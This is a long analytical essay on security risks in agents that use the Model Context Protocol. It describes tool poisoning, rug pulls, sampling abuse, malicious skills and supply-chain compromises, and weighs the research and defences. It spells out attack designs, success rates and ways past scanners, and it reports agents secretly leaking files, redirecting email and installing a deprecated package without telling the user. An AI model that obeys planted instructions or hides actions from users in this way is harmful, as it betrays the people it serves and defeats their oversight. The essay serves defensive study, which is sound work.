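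| Attacker control | Medium on the study's scale, because commenting takes an account, though anyone can open one | Slight: an outsider could pay money in and change the number |
| Expressive output | High: free text | Low: a number |
| Absent sanitisation | Usually met, and hard to avoid without losing the content | Hardly matters, since there is nothing to remove |

Of the four preconditions, the balance tool mainly fails to meet expressive output. An outsider can change the balance the model reads by paying in £5, but can't write a request that way. A wrong or manipulated number could still mislead the agent into a bad decision, just as a false claim in a bug report could, and none of the four preconditions measures that risk.

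A small change to the balance tool removes the difference. Suppose its developer adds the last five transactions to its output, each with the payment reference that the sender typed. Anyone who can send the user a penny can now put a line of free text into the agent's context. The tool's name and purpose may stay much the same, and its users would probably see the change as an improvement.

### Should the server filter what it returns?

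One objection is that a server which passes an attacker's instructions to a model isn't working correctly, and that its developers should clean its output. The study partly supports this objection. All six effectively sanitised tools received an "implausible" verdict, and many tools return text that their task doesn't require. For example, a tool that confirms a change to a Slack group doesn't need to repeat the description. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers start by returning only an identifier, a count or a status when that is enough. This removes the attack path entirely, and the user loses little.

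But it doesn't help with tools whose purpose is to return text. A filter on bug reports would have to keep the steps for reproducing a bug and remove the attacker's instructions. The server would struggle to tell them apart because it has no access to the conversation or the other servers, so it can't check what the user asked for or what else the agent can reach. The same request to read the author's other repositories is harmless if the agent can access only public code, but dangerous if it can access private code.

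Filters that look for suspicious wording are also easy to get around. Zhang and colleagues rated six tools from their source code and counted pattern-based filtering among the effective defences, but they also warn that short or adapted attacks may slip past rule-based filters. Nobody attacked the six tools with text written to defeat their protections. Supabase wrapped query results in a warning that tells the model not to follow commands inside them, and also experimented with models that detect dangerous content. Supabase says these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

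It is still worth having a server label outside content and keep it separate from its own messages. The host, which can see the whole agent, can then decide how to treat that content.

### Is the model alone to blame?

The opposite objection is that the server did nothing wrong and the fault lies entirely with the model. The issue was only text until Claude acted on it. Either server would have been safe with a model that never followed instructions from strangers, and models that do follow them are also unsafe with a web browser or an email inbox. Supabase makes a similar argument, saying that the vulnerability comes from how language models interact with tools and is not specific to MCP.

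Much of this is right. The model's decision is a necessary step in each of these attacks, and MCP did not create the weakness. If future models almost never followed planted instructions, this section's argument would still hold but would matter much less in practice.

But the model's step is only one of several that the attack needs. With the same model reading the same text, the Supabase scenario fails if the agent connects under a role that can't read the token table, and the GitHub demonstration fails if the agent can open only the public repository. The code that wrote the debugging output in Hardy's case was likewise harmless until somebody changed what it was allowed to do, though his programmers could have blamed it because the damage occurred there.

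The model also lacks information it needs to decide correctly. Invariant Labs used a carefully trained model that was new at the time, and they argue that general training cannot anticipate every organisation's security requirements. In their demonstration, the user had asked the agent to look at some issues, one of which asked for a chapter about the author. A cautious human assistant would probably have checked before publishing a salary. Many other cases are less obvious. The owner knows whether a project's name is confidential, or whether a particular repository may appear in a public pull request, but may never have written this down anywhere the model can read.

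Blaming only the model would also leave the developer waiting for someone else to fix it. The developer can't retrain the model or stop strangers from posting bug reports. But the developer chose to connect the private file store and the public issue tracker to the same agent, and can disconnect one of them immediately.

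## What can a hostile server do through its tool descriptions?

The operator of a hostile server can put instructions for the model in a tool's description, an attack known as tool poisoning. The host requests the descriptions when it lists a server's tools and normally puts them in the context before the model chooses its first action, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to fetch anything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *MCP-ITP* that hosts typically load the descriptions as part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that models learn to obey. The model is therefore more likely to obey instructions in a tool description than instructions in a bug report.

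An attacker hardly needs malicious tool descriptions if their server runs locally without a sandbox, because its code can already read the user's files. An attacker who runs a remote server has to get the agent to misuse the agent's other tools for them, and a tool description is one way to do that.

### Two demonstrations in Cursor

The name comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025). The first demonstration used a tool that adds two numbers. Its description included instructions for the model to read two files before using the tool, pass their contents along in an extra text parameter, and talk about arithmetic without mentioning the files. One file was Cursor's MCP configuration, which often holds credentials for the user's other servers, and the other was a private key for logging in to other machines. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read both files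 and sent them to the server.

Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a simplified version of it. Even the expanded view left out the key, so the user approved what looked like an addition.

For the second demonstration, Invariant Labs connected a trusted server with an email tool and a hostile server with another tool for adding numbers. The hostile tool's description contained a false rule that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to one particular address. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. It didn't tell the user about the change, which was visible only in the arguments of the call. The attack worked even if the user never used the addition tool, because its description was in the same context as the email tool.

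The notification describes Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier as susceptible too, but it reports experiments only in Cursor and gives no success rates.

### Schemas and annotations

The operator also writes the input schema, and the model reads its parameter names and default values too. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared these fields by putting a short instruction to call a logging tool in the tool's name, a parameter's name, a default value and the description, one at a time. The description worked best across 160 GitHub tasks with GPT-4o. It also has room for whole sentences, while names and default values have to look like code.

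The schema is still worth reviewing, because it can include a written explanation of each parameter, which the study did not test separately. The July 2026 revision of the protocol also gives reviewers more to check, since it allows more elaborate schemas with alternatives, conditions and references to other definitions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Hosts must not automatically follow references to outside addresses, because an operator could then keep part of a schema where a reviewer would never see it.

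A server's operator can also put text in a tool's annotations, which include its display title. In the debate over the Model Context Protocol specification, Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title, but the protocol left each client to decide how much weight to give them.

### A trusted tool's name

The Model Context Protocol identifies each tool by its name, but two unrelated servers can use the same name. If a hostile server and the real file store both offer a `read_file` tool, the host has to select which one receives a call. A host that keeps whichever tool it loaded last could send the call and its arguments to the attacker, who can also return a false result. Willison describes this as a malicious server intercepting calls made to a trusted one.

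A host can prevent the mix-up by adding the server's name to each tool's name. The model may still pick the wrong tool, because it chooses partly by description and the attacker can copy the description too.

### Changing the description after approval

In a rug pull, the operator publishes a harmless tool, waits for users to approve it and then changes the description. Invariant Labs point out that when an attacker combines this with the email trick, the user approved the tool when it was harmless, the agent never calls it, and the log of the agent's actions lists only trusted tools.

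Two recent changes to the protocol affect attacks through tool descriptions but don't prevent them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's tool list is no longer supposed to vary between connections. An honest server therefore gives a security scanner the same list as everyone else, but a hostile server can break the rule. The server also now sets how long a host may reuse a saved copy of the list, and once that time runs out, the host may fetch a poisoned list.

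### Poisoning a tool that the agent never calls

Li and colleagues built a program that writes tool descriptions for this kind of indirect attack, which they call implicit tool poisoning. Suppose the user asks the agent to read a file on an honest server. The attacker wants the agent to call a more powerful tool on that same server instead, such as one that overwrites files. The attacker influences this choice through the description of a poisoned tool on their own server, which the agent doesn't need to call. A monitor that watches for calls to suspicious tools does not detect the attack, because the agent calls only legitimate ones.

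The program, MCP-ITP, uses three models. DeepSeek-V3 writes candidate descriptions, Qwen3-32b plays the victim on a set of sample requests, and Qwen3-8b judges whether each candidate looks malicious. For each sample request, a candidate earns one point if the victim calls the tool the attacker wants it to call and half a point if it calls the poisoned tool, and it loses points if the judge flags it. DeepSeek-V3 then revises the best candidate using feedback, for up to three rounds. The attacker needs to know which tools the honest server offers, but not the user's real requests or the internals of the victim's model.

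Li and colleagues tested the results on 548 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark built on 45 real servers, and compared them with the benchmark's own hand-written attacks. They used nine models, three of them with reasoning both on and off, for twelve settings in total. This table gives the attack success rates for nine of those settings.

| Model | Hand-written | MCP-ITP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2% | 84.2% |
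| o1-mini | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning off | 9.5% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-235b, reasoning on | 32.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-235b, reasoning off | 8.0% | 16.5% |

Reasoning made every Qwen3 model more vulnerable, perhaps because a model that thinks through its available tools gives more weight to a false rule about them. Li and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are easier to fool. Their results don't support this well, since the largest Qwen3 model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion-parameter one, both with and without reasoning. They ran each setting only once, on models that are now old, and left invalid responses out of the calculation.

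They also tried opening the poisoned description with a copy or paraphrase of the trusted tool's description. That raised the attack's success rate in four settings and lowered it in eight, so imitation doesn't reliably help.

### An extra call after the work is done

In the attack that Hu and colleagues studied, the agent completes the user's task and then calls a logging tool on the attacker's server before it replies. The call contains the user's request, the name of the server that handled it, that server's response and the agent's planned reply. The user may not suspect anything, because the answer is usually right.

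The poisoned description has four parts: when to make the call, which tool to call, an official-sounding reason such as compliance, and a statement that the step is required. With GPT-4o on GitHub tasks, the attack succeeded at most 12.4% of the time when the description only named the tool, and up to 66.8% when it had all four parts. Leaving out the timing weakened the attack most, lowering the best result to 34.3%.

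The main experiment used 555 requests, five servers (GitHub, maps, payments, market data and browser control) and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B). GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call on the market data or browser control servers, which left 18 combinations of model and server. In those, the attack succeeded 62.64% to 100% of the time, and a successful call had on average 77% to 96% of the four fields correct.

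Claude Sonnet 4 made the extra call in at least 96% of runs on every server. A simpler instruction without the four-part structure had already worked on it at least 98% of the time. The structure mattered much more with GPT-4o.

The task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points in 16 of the 18 combinations. In the other two, both with GPT-5, it fell by 21.5 points on GitHub and 18.4 points on maps, enough for a regular user to notice something wrong. Hu and colleagues also saw the extra call in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they tried only one configuration of each. In every case, the host had to allow the call without asking the user to approve it separately.

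Two prompt-injection methods from earlier research succeeded less than 5% of the time in the same GitHub test with GPT-4o. Li and colleagues likewise report that injections written for tool responses mostly fail when an attacker moves them into tool descriptions. The injections that work in descriptions tend to read like documentation and include a rule about when one tool must follow another. Legitimate descriptions contain such rules too, so scanners have trouble telling the two apart.

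### What the developer sees

Suppose the developer adds a fourth server to the coding assistant, a remote time zone converter run by an attacker. The server's tool description includes a made-up rule that the agent must send a copy of any source file to a "compatibility service" before editing it. The developer then asks the agent to fix a simple bug.

| What happens | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
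| The host connects to the new server and loads its tool description | The server's name, and perhaps a short summary of the tool |
| The host puts all the descriptions in the context with the request | Only the request |
| The agent reads the bug reports and opens a private source file | Two trusted tools doing what the task requires |
| The agent sends the file to the attacker with the web-request tool | Perhaps an approval dialog for a trusted tool, with most of the file out of view |
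| The agent edits the file and runs the tests | A working fix |

The agent never converts a time. The developer has two chances to stop the leak, when the server's description first arrives and when the web request needs approval. The only obvious clue in the request is an unfamiliar address, which the developer may assume is related to the project. If the attack fails, the more likely reason is that the model ignored the rule than that the developer noticed the attack.

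### Servers that ask the model for output

MCP also has a feature called sampling, which reverses the usual direction of a request. The server sends a prompt, the host runs it through its own model, and the server receives the output. An issue tracker might legitimately use this to summarise a long discussion without paying for its own model. A hostile server can use it to give the model instructions directly, without putting them in a tool description or response.

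The Model Context Protocol specification includes some safeguards. A client has to declare that it supports sampling, and the June 2025 version recommended that a person always be able to refuse a request and to view and edit the prompt. By November 2025, the specification also let a server ask for the model to use tools while answering.

In *Breaking the Protocol*, a January 2026 analysis of the specification, Maloyan and Namiot argue that these safeguards fall short because a server can label its own prompt as a user's message. The model then receives it in the same form as something the user typed. They examined Claude Desktop, Cursor and the coding extension Continue, and found nothing on screen that distinguished a server's prompts from the user's. In their tests, attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time overall, with rates of 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 71.4% for GPT-4o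 and 72.1% for Llama 3.1 70B.

The weakness is plausible, but I would not lean on the exact figures.

The paper describes servers as declaring the sampling capability, but the specification requires clients to declare it. The paper also cites a "v1.0" of the protocol, whose versions are identified by date. The three models all date from 2024. The paper doesn't report whether the three hosts let servers use sampling, and if they didn't, the missing label means little.

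The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling, and Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* tells developers to have the server call a model provider directly, with its own key. A hostile server's prompts would then go to a model that has no connection to the user's agent. But sampling keeps working on older connections for at least twelve months, so hostile servers could still use it until July 2027 or later in hosts that support it.

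### Five defences and what they miss

Most of the proposed defences against tool poisoning check the tool's definition, meaning its name, description, schema and annotations, before the model reads it.

| Defence | Poisoned from the start | Reused name | False rule about another tool | Rug pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show users the full description | If they read it and see the problem | If they notice two similar tools | If they read it and see the problem | Only if the host shows the change |
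| Scan descriptions | Catches some | Only if it compares servers | Catches some | Only if it scans again |
| Fix the approved version by hash | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sign definitions | No, if the attacker has a valid signature | Yes, if the host checks who signed | No, if the attacker has a valid signature | Stops outsiders but not the operator |
| Refuse duplicate names | No | Exact copies only | No | Only if the new version copies a name |

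Invariant Labs recommend showing users the whole description, with the text meant for the model clearly marked. This would reveal the attack in their addition tool to anyone who read the description. But a well-written false rule is harder to recognise, and a user with fifty tools is unlikely to read every description.

Showing the arguments of each call helps too, but only if people can see them. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven hosts in November 2025 with four poisoned tools. The tools tried to read private files, record the use of other tools, create a disguised link, and download and run a script. Of the 28 attacks, 5 succeeded fully, 7 succeeded partly and 16 failed. Four of the five full successes were against Cursor. Claude Desktop and the coding extension Cline displayed every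 argument in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read the long ones, where stolen data would be.

Five of the seven hosts did not check descriptions at all, and the other two checked them only partly. Many of the attacks failed because the model refused, so changing the model could remove the protection. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model. Their test can't quite show this, because the hosts ran different models. Cursor used its default mix, Gemini CLI used one of Google's models, and most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

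Scanners have missed most tool descriptions written to avoid them. Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, flagged between 0.3% and 1.0% of MCP-ITP's descriptions, depending on the model it used, and a second detector flagged 22% to 31%. The second detector caught 77% of the hand-written descriptions when it used o1-mini, so scanning does work against less careful attackers.

Hu and colleagues tested three scanners on 100 of their poisoned descriptions. DataSentinel, a prompt-injection detector, caught none, and GPT-4o caught 11%. The third, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of instructions, caught 91% but also flagged 136 of 159 harmless descriptions. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 tools were poisoned, it would flag about 9 of them and about 847 of the 990 harmless ones. Hu and colleagues suggest that the host instead authorise each secondary call separately, regardless of the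 description, but they did not test this.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. A host can store the hash of each definition when the user approves it and refuse to load a different version. This is the most dependable of the five defences, but it protects only against rug pulls. The hash has to cover the schema and annotations as well as the description, or a hostile operator can put new text in those fields. The operator can also put instructions in a tool's responses or error messages, which the hash doesn't cover. Honest updates change the hash too, and a user who has to approve a new version every week may stop reading them.

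A digital signature shows who issued a tool definition and that nobody has altered it since. This helps against an outsider who tampers with a trusted server's definitions or a newcomer who poses as a well-known publisher, but not against an attacker who signs a poisoned tool under a valid identity. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge this limit in their proposal, AttestMCP, in which companies such as Anthropic would certify what each server may do. In their tests, AttestMCP reduced the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%.

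That reduction can't be credited to signing alone, because AttestMCP also labels sampling requests with their origin and asks the user before data moves between servers. The result assumes that users read those requests carefully. The paper's figures for attacks that spread between servers are also inconsistent. It reports that 8.7% of these attacks succeed against AttestMCP, but elsewhere it gives that figure for a complete ban on data moving between servers. In that comparison, 31.7% of attacks succeeded when the user was asked, which is AttestMCP's default.

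Refusing duplicate names takes little effort and stops a hostile `read_file` from replacing the real one. The host has to apply the rule across all its servers and keep the tool that the user approved first, or an attacker could use a duplicate to disable a trusted tool. An attacker can still choose a slightly different name, such as `read_files`, and neither the email demonstration nor MCP-ITP depended on a duplicate name.

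## How does a hostile or compromised server get into an agent?

A poisoned tool description has no effect until someone connects the server that supplies it. Most local servers come from a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, or directly from a GitHub repository. Attackers were abusing these channels long before agents existed. But a developer who uses agents may install several small programs by authors they have never heard of, and may let a model choose them.

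### Servers that imitate something useful

In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported on GitHub repositories that posed as MCP servers for two crypto exchanges, Lighter and Aster. Traders there earn points towards token giveaways, and the servers offered to check a wallet's trading volume and eligibility. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes what happened after a user copied one to a Windows machine and pointed an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline at it:

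1. The host started the server as a subprocess, as it does with any local server.
2. A hidden task began before the agent had called a tool.
3. About 18 seconds into Apiiro's test, after installing its dependencies, the server fetched an encrypted payload and loaded it into memory.
4. The payload included a program that steals data and another that watches the clipboard. When the user copied a crypto address, the second program replaced it with one of the attackers' 23 addresses.

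The model played no part in this. The user's only real chance to refuse was before the server first started, because an approval prompt for a later tool call would have come too late.

The 23 addresses had received about $49,900 at mid-November prices. This isn't a measure of victims' losses, and Apiiro didn't say how many victims there were.

The attackers put a lot of work into making the fake repositories easy to find. Apiiro ran 54 searches that a developer might plausibly make on GitHub, and a fake repository came first in 18. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 looked like part of a single batch. A bot had made all but 104 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code. A developer who judged the projects by their stars and recent activity would have thought they were healthy.

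A larger campaign, which the security company Island calls FakeGit, peaked in April 2026. Island found about 7,600 malicious repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers (Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026)). They delivered SmartLoader, a malware installer, which then installed a program that steals passwords and login sessions. One repository copied the name and layout of a project with 67,000 stars, and one account's name differed from a known developer's by a single character.

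Straiker, another security company, had already described a copy of a server for the Oura health-tracking ring, and the copy delivered the same malware. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that the attackers had created a network of fake GitHub accounts around the copy and submitted it to MCP Market, a public directory of servers. Island later found more than 600 listings for FakeGit repositories in such directories. Some directories copy a repository's README in full, including the malicious download link, so users may see the link on a site they trust more than GitHub.

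### Postmark's name on someone else's package

The npm package `postmark-mcp` let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. On 17 September 2025 its developer released version 1.0.16, which added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

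The server added the hidden recipient after it received the tool call. The call contained only what the agent intended to send, and the server's reply confirmed that the message had gone out, so neither the model nor a user who carefully read an approval dialog could have noticed the copy. Koi's report suggests at one point that the agent obeys an instruction to copy the emails, but the code did not need the model to do this.

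The postmark-mcp case is better described as an imitation with a delayed payload than as a trusted package that turned bad, which is how people usually cite it. Koi writes of fifteen clean versions and of a tool that can be legitimate for months before an update corrupts it. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* gives a much shorter timeline. The developer published version 1.0.0 on 15 September and had reached 1.0.18 by 17 September, so the package was harmless for about two days. Postmark says that it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own server on npm, which left the name free. Anyone who reviewed a clean version once and then accepted updates automatically would still have installed the malicious one.

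Estimates of the damage vary widely. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that a fifth of these led to active use. The Hacker News (2025) put total downloads at 1,643. Registry download counts include automatic copying by mirrors and scanners, so far fewer people could have been affected than either source implies. The developer deleted the package soon after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept running.

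### A hijacked official release

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents, on PyPI. Both versions used the package's genuine name and, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*, came from the publisher account associated with Microsoft. The package is a framework, not an MCP server, but its code runs on the same machine with much the same access.

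Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* draws on analyses by the security companies StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket. The attacker added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran even if nobody used the framework, which still worked normally. The code collected passwords and access keys from settings, credential files and the memory of up to 300 other running programs. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services, though StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service issued them.

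PyPI blocked the first malicious version after 31 minutes. The attacker uploaded a second two minutes later, and PyPI removed it after about eight minutes. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* estimates that the malicious versions were downloaded around 150 times, based on the package's usual rate of about 287 downloads an hour. Applying that rate to both periods gives closer to 190. Both numbers are far below the 192,534 monthly downloads that early reports used to convey the scale.

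The three companies do not explain in their reports how the attacker gained the right to publish. According to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, Microsoft closed the framework's source code repository as a precaution and could not say at the end of November when it would reopen. Microsoft also told affected developers to rebuild their environments from scratch, because reverting to a clean version does not recover stolen credentials.

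### When an agent helps to publish the bad release

An attacker can also use one agent to reach the users of another. Suppose an open-source project runs an agent that sorts incoming bug reports on a system with access to the credentials for publishing new versions. A stranger's bug report could then affect everyone who installs the next release, even if their own agents never read anything the attacker wrote.

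The best-known example is an attack on the coding agent Cline in early 2026. Feedbagel's *Microsoft open source packages compromised with credential-stealing malware targeting AI coding agents*, a page of news summaries, includes an item that fits this case but doesn't name Cline. In it, an injection in the title of a GitHub issue led to a malicious npm package and about 4,000 compromised developer machines. The item is weak evidence for that number, which may count downloads rather than machines. The mechanism is plausible because other cases document each of its two steps separately. In the first, planted text reaches an agent through a tool that works correctly, and in the second, a malicious release is published under a genuine name.

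### Skills, with and without code

A skill, unlike a bug report, is supposed to contain instructions that the agent follows. The agent may also look for a suitable skill by itself when it starts a task.

Attackers have already used this route in a campaign known as ClawHavoc, placing malicious skills in the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular agent framework. The skills secretly sent out cloud credentials and took over developers' environments, according to *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

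Scanners can look for malicious code in a skill, so Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to include any. They wrote skills in ordinary prose that presented data theft as a compliance rule or routine reporting. The agent then wrote the malicious code itself while carrying out a harmless request, such as analysing recent changes to a project. In one comparison, they wrote the attack into the same skill as source code, as an explicit command in the text, and in prose alone. The scanners blocked the first two versions but passed the third, which led Claude Code, running on the model MiniMax-M2.7, to leak the machine's credentials.

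The full experiment covered three agents (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex), three models (GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.7) and 600 tasks.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete leak of the targeted data, range of averages | 36.00% to 62.11% |
| Complete leak, most vulnerable configuration | 77.67% |
| Running the attacker's chosen commands, range of averages | 30.56% to 64.44% |
| Running commands, most vulnerable configuration | 67.33% |
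| Scanners' detection of earlier kinds of malicious skill | Up to 99.81% |
| Scanners' detection of the first prose skills | 0.00% |
| Scanners' detection after automatic rewriting to improve the attack | Up to 33.33% |

These rates assume that the user has already installed the skill, so they measure only the last part of the attack. They also assume that the attacker knows the agent's default instructions and tools, which is realistic for open-source agents. One of the two scanners, SkillScan, mainly searches for suspicious code, and the skills contained none, which helps explain the detection rate of zero. The rise in detection to 33.33% after rewriting suggests that making the attack more effective may also make it easier to detect.

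Liu and colleagues also argue that models with more training in following instructions are easier to deceive in this way. This is plausible, because the attack puts instructions where a model normally receives them, but three models are too few to establish this.

### Letting the agent choose

When a developer asks a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP", the model decides which package to install. Glow Labs, a security research group, studied transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing servers whose authors had abandoned them. In one session, the agent chose an old reference server by Anthropic over GitHub's own server. Anthropic had archived the old server's repository with a notice that it would receive no more security updates.

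Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*. In 98% of those sessions, the name of the old package appears to have come from the model's training data, and in the rest the user had asked for it. The 98% therefore doesn't measure how often agents choose deprecated servers. The pattern appeared with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and in several agents.

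The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Checking the registry first doesn't always stop an agent from installing a deprecated package. One agent looked up a package, received a reply that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

Glow Labs found four serious flaws in MCP servers that were abandoned rather than hostile. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who plants text in the agent's context can make the agent start any other program in place of the browser, and the user's earlier approval for web browsing covers the call. Glow Labs knew of no attacks that had used the flaw. The maintainers replied that they no longer support the server, so the flaw will remain unless they change their minds.

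Agents can also pick a server that is hostile from the start. Island asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for Walmart, and both recommended the same malicious repository first. When asked for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code recommended a genuine one but also passed on installation steps from a malicious one, including advice to ignore a Windows warning. On some other attempts, it examined the malicious skill's repository properly and declined to suggest it. In these tests, the attacker only needed to publish a repository that the agent would find, without sending anyone a link.

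### Flaws that open a genuine server

An attacker who can't publish a server may be able to misuse one that is already installed. In 2025 the security firm Cyata reported three flaws in `mcp-server-git`, a reference server that Anthropic published for other developers to learn from. It gives agents access to Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code.

Techzine describes the three flaws. One tool could create a repository anywhere on the machine. Another passed text from the model to Git without checking it, so an attacker could insert extra options and overwrite files. The third flaw let an agent work on repositories the user had not allowed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* adds that an attacker could exploit all three on a default installation just by influencing something the agent would read, such as a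 README.

On a machine that also had Anthropic's Filesystem server, which reads and writes ordinary files, the attacker could go further:

1. Planted text in a README reaches the model.
2. The agent creates a Git repository in a directory of the attacker's choice.
3. Using the Filesystem server, the agent writes a settings file there. Git allows such files to name a command that it should run on the contents of a project.
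4. The next suitable Git operation runs the attacker's command.

The Filesystem server worked as intended when it wrote the file, which was dangerous only because of the Git server's flaw. A developer who assessed the two servers separately might have concluded that neither could run commands. Anthropic released fixes in December 2025 and removed the tool for creating repositories.

Akamai looked for more conventional errors in about 300 official MCP servers, using an automated tool with AI support, and found vulnerabilities in three:

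- **Apache Doris**, a database for data analysis. The server checked the query itself but not the name of the database, which it placed in front of the query. An attacker could put a whole extra command in the name. Apache fixed this in December 2025.
- **Apache Pinot**, another analytics database. When set up for access over the web, the server required no login and accepted any query that began with the word SELECT. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. StarTree, which maintains the server, has since added an optional login, but the weak check on queries remains.
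- **Alibaba RDS**, a service for managing databases. Anyone who could reach one part of the server could retrieve descriptions of the database's tables. Alibaba decided not to fix it.

The Doris flaw is a SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent. Unlike prompt injection, these problems have well-known fixes, which the developers had not applied. Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem. Three in 300 is not strong support for that claim, although an automated search could easily have missed others.

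Automated searches also raise many false alarms. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser analysed more than 19,000 open-source repositories of MCP servers for the security company Trend Micro. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities their AI system identified were exploitable. A count of possible flaws in MCP servers could therefore be about 25 times the number that attackers can exploit.

### Is it a flaw that MCP runs commands?

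In April 2026 OX Security, a company that sells software supply-chain security, claimed to have found a fundamental weakness in MCP that put up to 200,000 servers at risk. Its researchers had been testing GPT Researcher, an application that lets a user add a local MCP server by supplying the command that starts it. They found that the application would run any command they typed, even if no MCP server started and the application returned an error. They traced this to Anthropic's MCP software and said they had run commands on six live services belonging to real companies (ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*).

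Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, because the user must explicitly approve the change to the settings file. It later updated its guidance to recommend caution with this type of connection, and it holds developers responsible for securing their own code.

Anthropic's position is reasonable on a developer's laptop. A host starts a local server by running a command, so a user who can choose the server can choose the command. But someone who is allowed to edit the server settings can normally run programs on the laptop anyway.

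The argument doesn't apply to a web application that accepts the same settings from its visitors. There, a stranger supplies the command, the company's machine runs it, and nobody with authority over that machine gives permission. OX's researchers say their work led to ten vulnerability reports rated high or critical, so a good number of developers had made this mistake. Their case for a safer default in the official software is stronger than their case that the protocol itself is broken. Anthropic could, for example, have the software accept only commands from an approved list, though that would inconvenience developers who write their own servers.

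### What a survey and a scanner test add

OX published a much broader survey in November 2026. It analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October. Infosecurity Magazine reports these results:

| Finding | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |
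| Instructions to send data out | | 44% |
| Runs on infrastructure that the publisher controls | 67% | |
| Malicious in the first version that OX observed | 82% | |

The percentages cover only components that OX had flagged as suspicious, so they don't mean that 22% of all MCP servers contain an injection. OX decided what to flag and sells products that address these problems, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The columns still show that a scanner that looks only for code that runs on installation would have missed every flagged skill.

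The 82% figure means that OX could find no harmless period for most of the flagged servers. In this respect they resemble the fake crypto-exchange servers more than the widely discussed rug pulls, in which a trusted tool later turns malicious.

Scanners have trouble detecting malicious behaviour even when it is in the code. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had language models write malicious tools, which the models did despite their safety training. A program checked whether each tool worked and differed enough from the earlier ones, and the model revised those that failed. A working tool cost from about 1.3 cents with GPT-4o to 3.3 cents with Claude Opus 4.6.

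The researchers produced 100 tools for each of 13 malicious behaviours, such as stealing credentials, deleting files and using the machine's processors for the attacker. They hid the same behaviours inside 5,727 real tools that otherwise worked as before, and set aside 4,846 harmless tools for comparison. They tested general malware and code scanners, including VirusTotal, Bandit and Semgrep, and three products designed for agent tools, from Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group. The scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

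Hu, Jia and colleagues deliberately varied their tools, so real attackers who reuse the same malware may be easier to catch. But some harmful behaviour is hard to recognise in any code because it resembles what harmless tools do. An email tool needs to set recipients, and the `postmark-mcp` attack added one more. One of the 13 behaviours is responding very slowly, which many harmless tools also do.

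### Many remote servers behind one network

Scanners that examine code can't check a remote server, because its code stays on someone else's machine. An outsider can still request the server's tool descriptions, unless it requires a login first. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers from two public directories and reached 76. Of these, 63 required a login before they would list their tools. A scanner could examine only seven, and it found nothing wrong with them.

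The logins that keep strangers out also keep out anyone who wants to check a server before connecting an agent to it. Sohail calls this a trade-off between security and observability.

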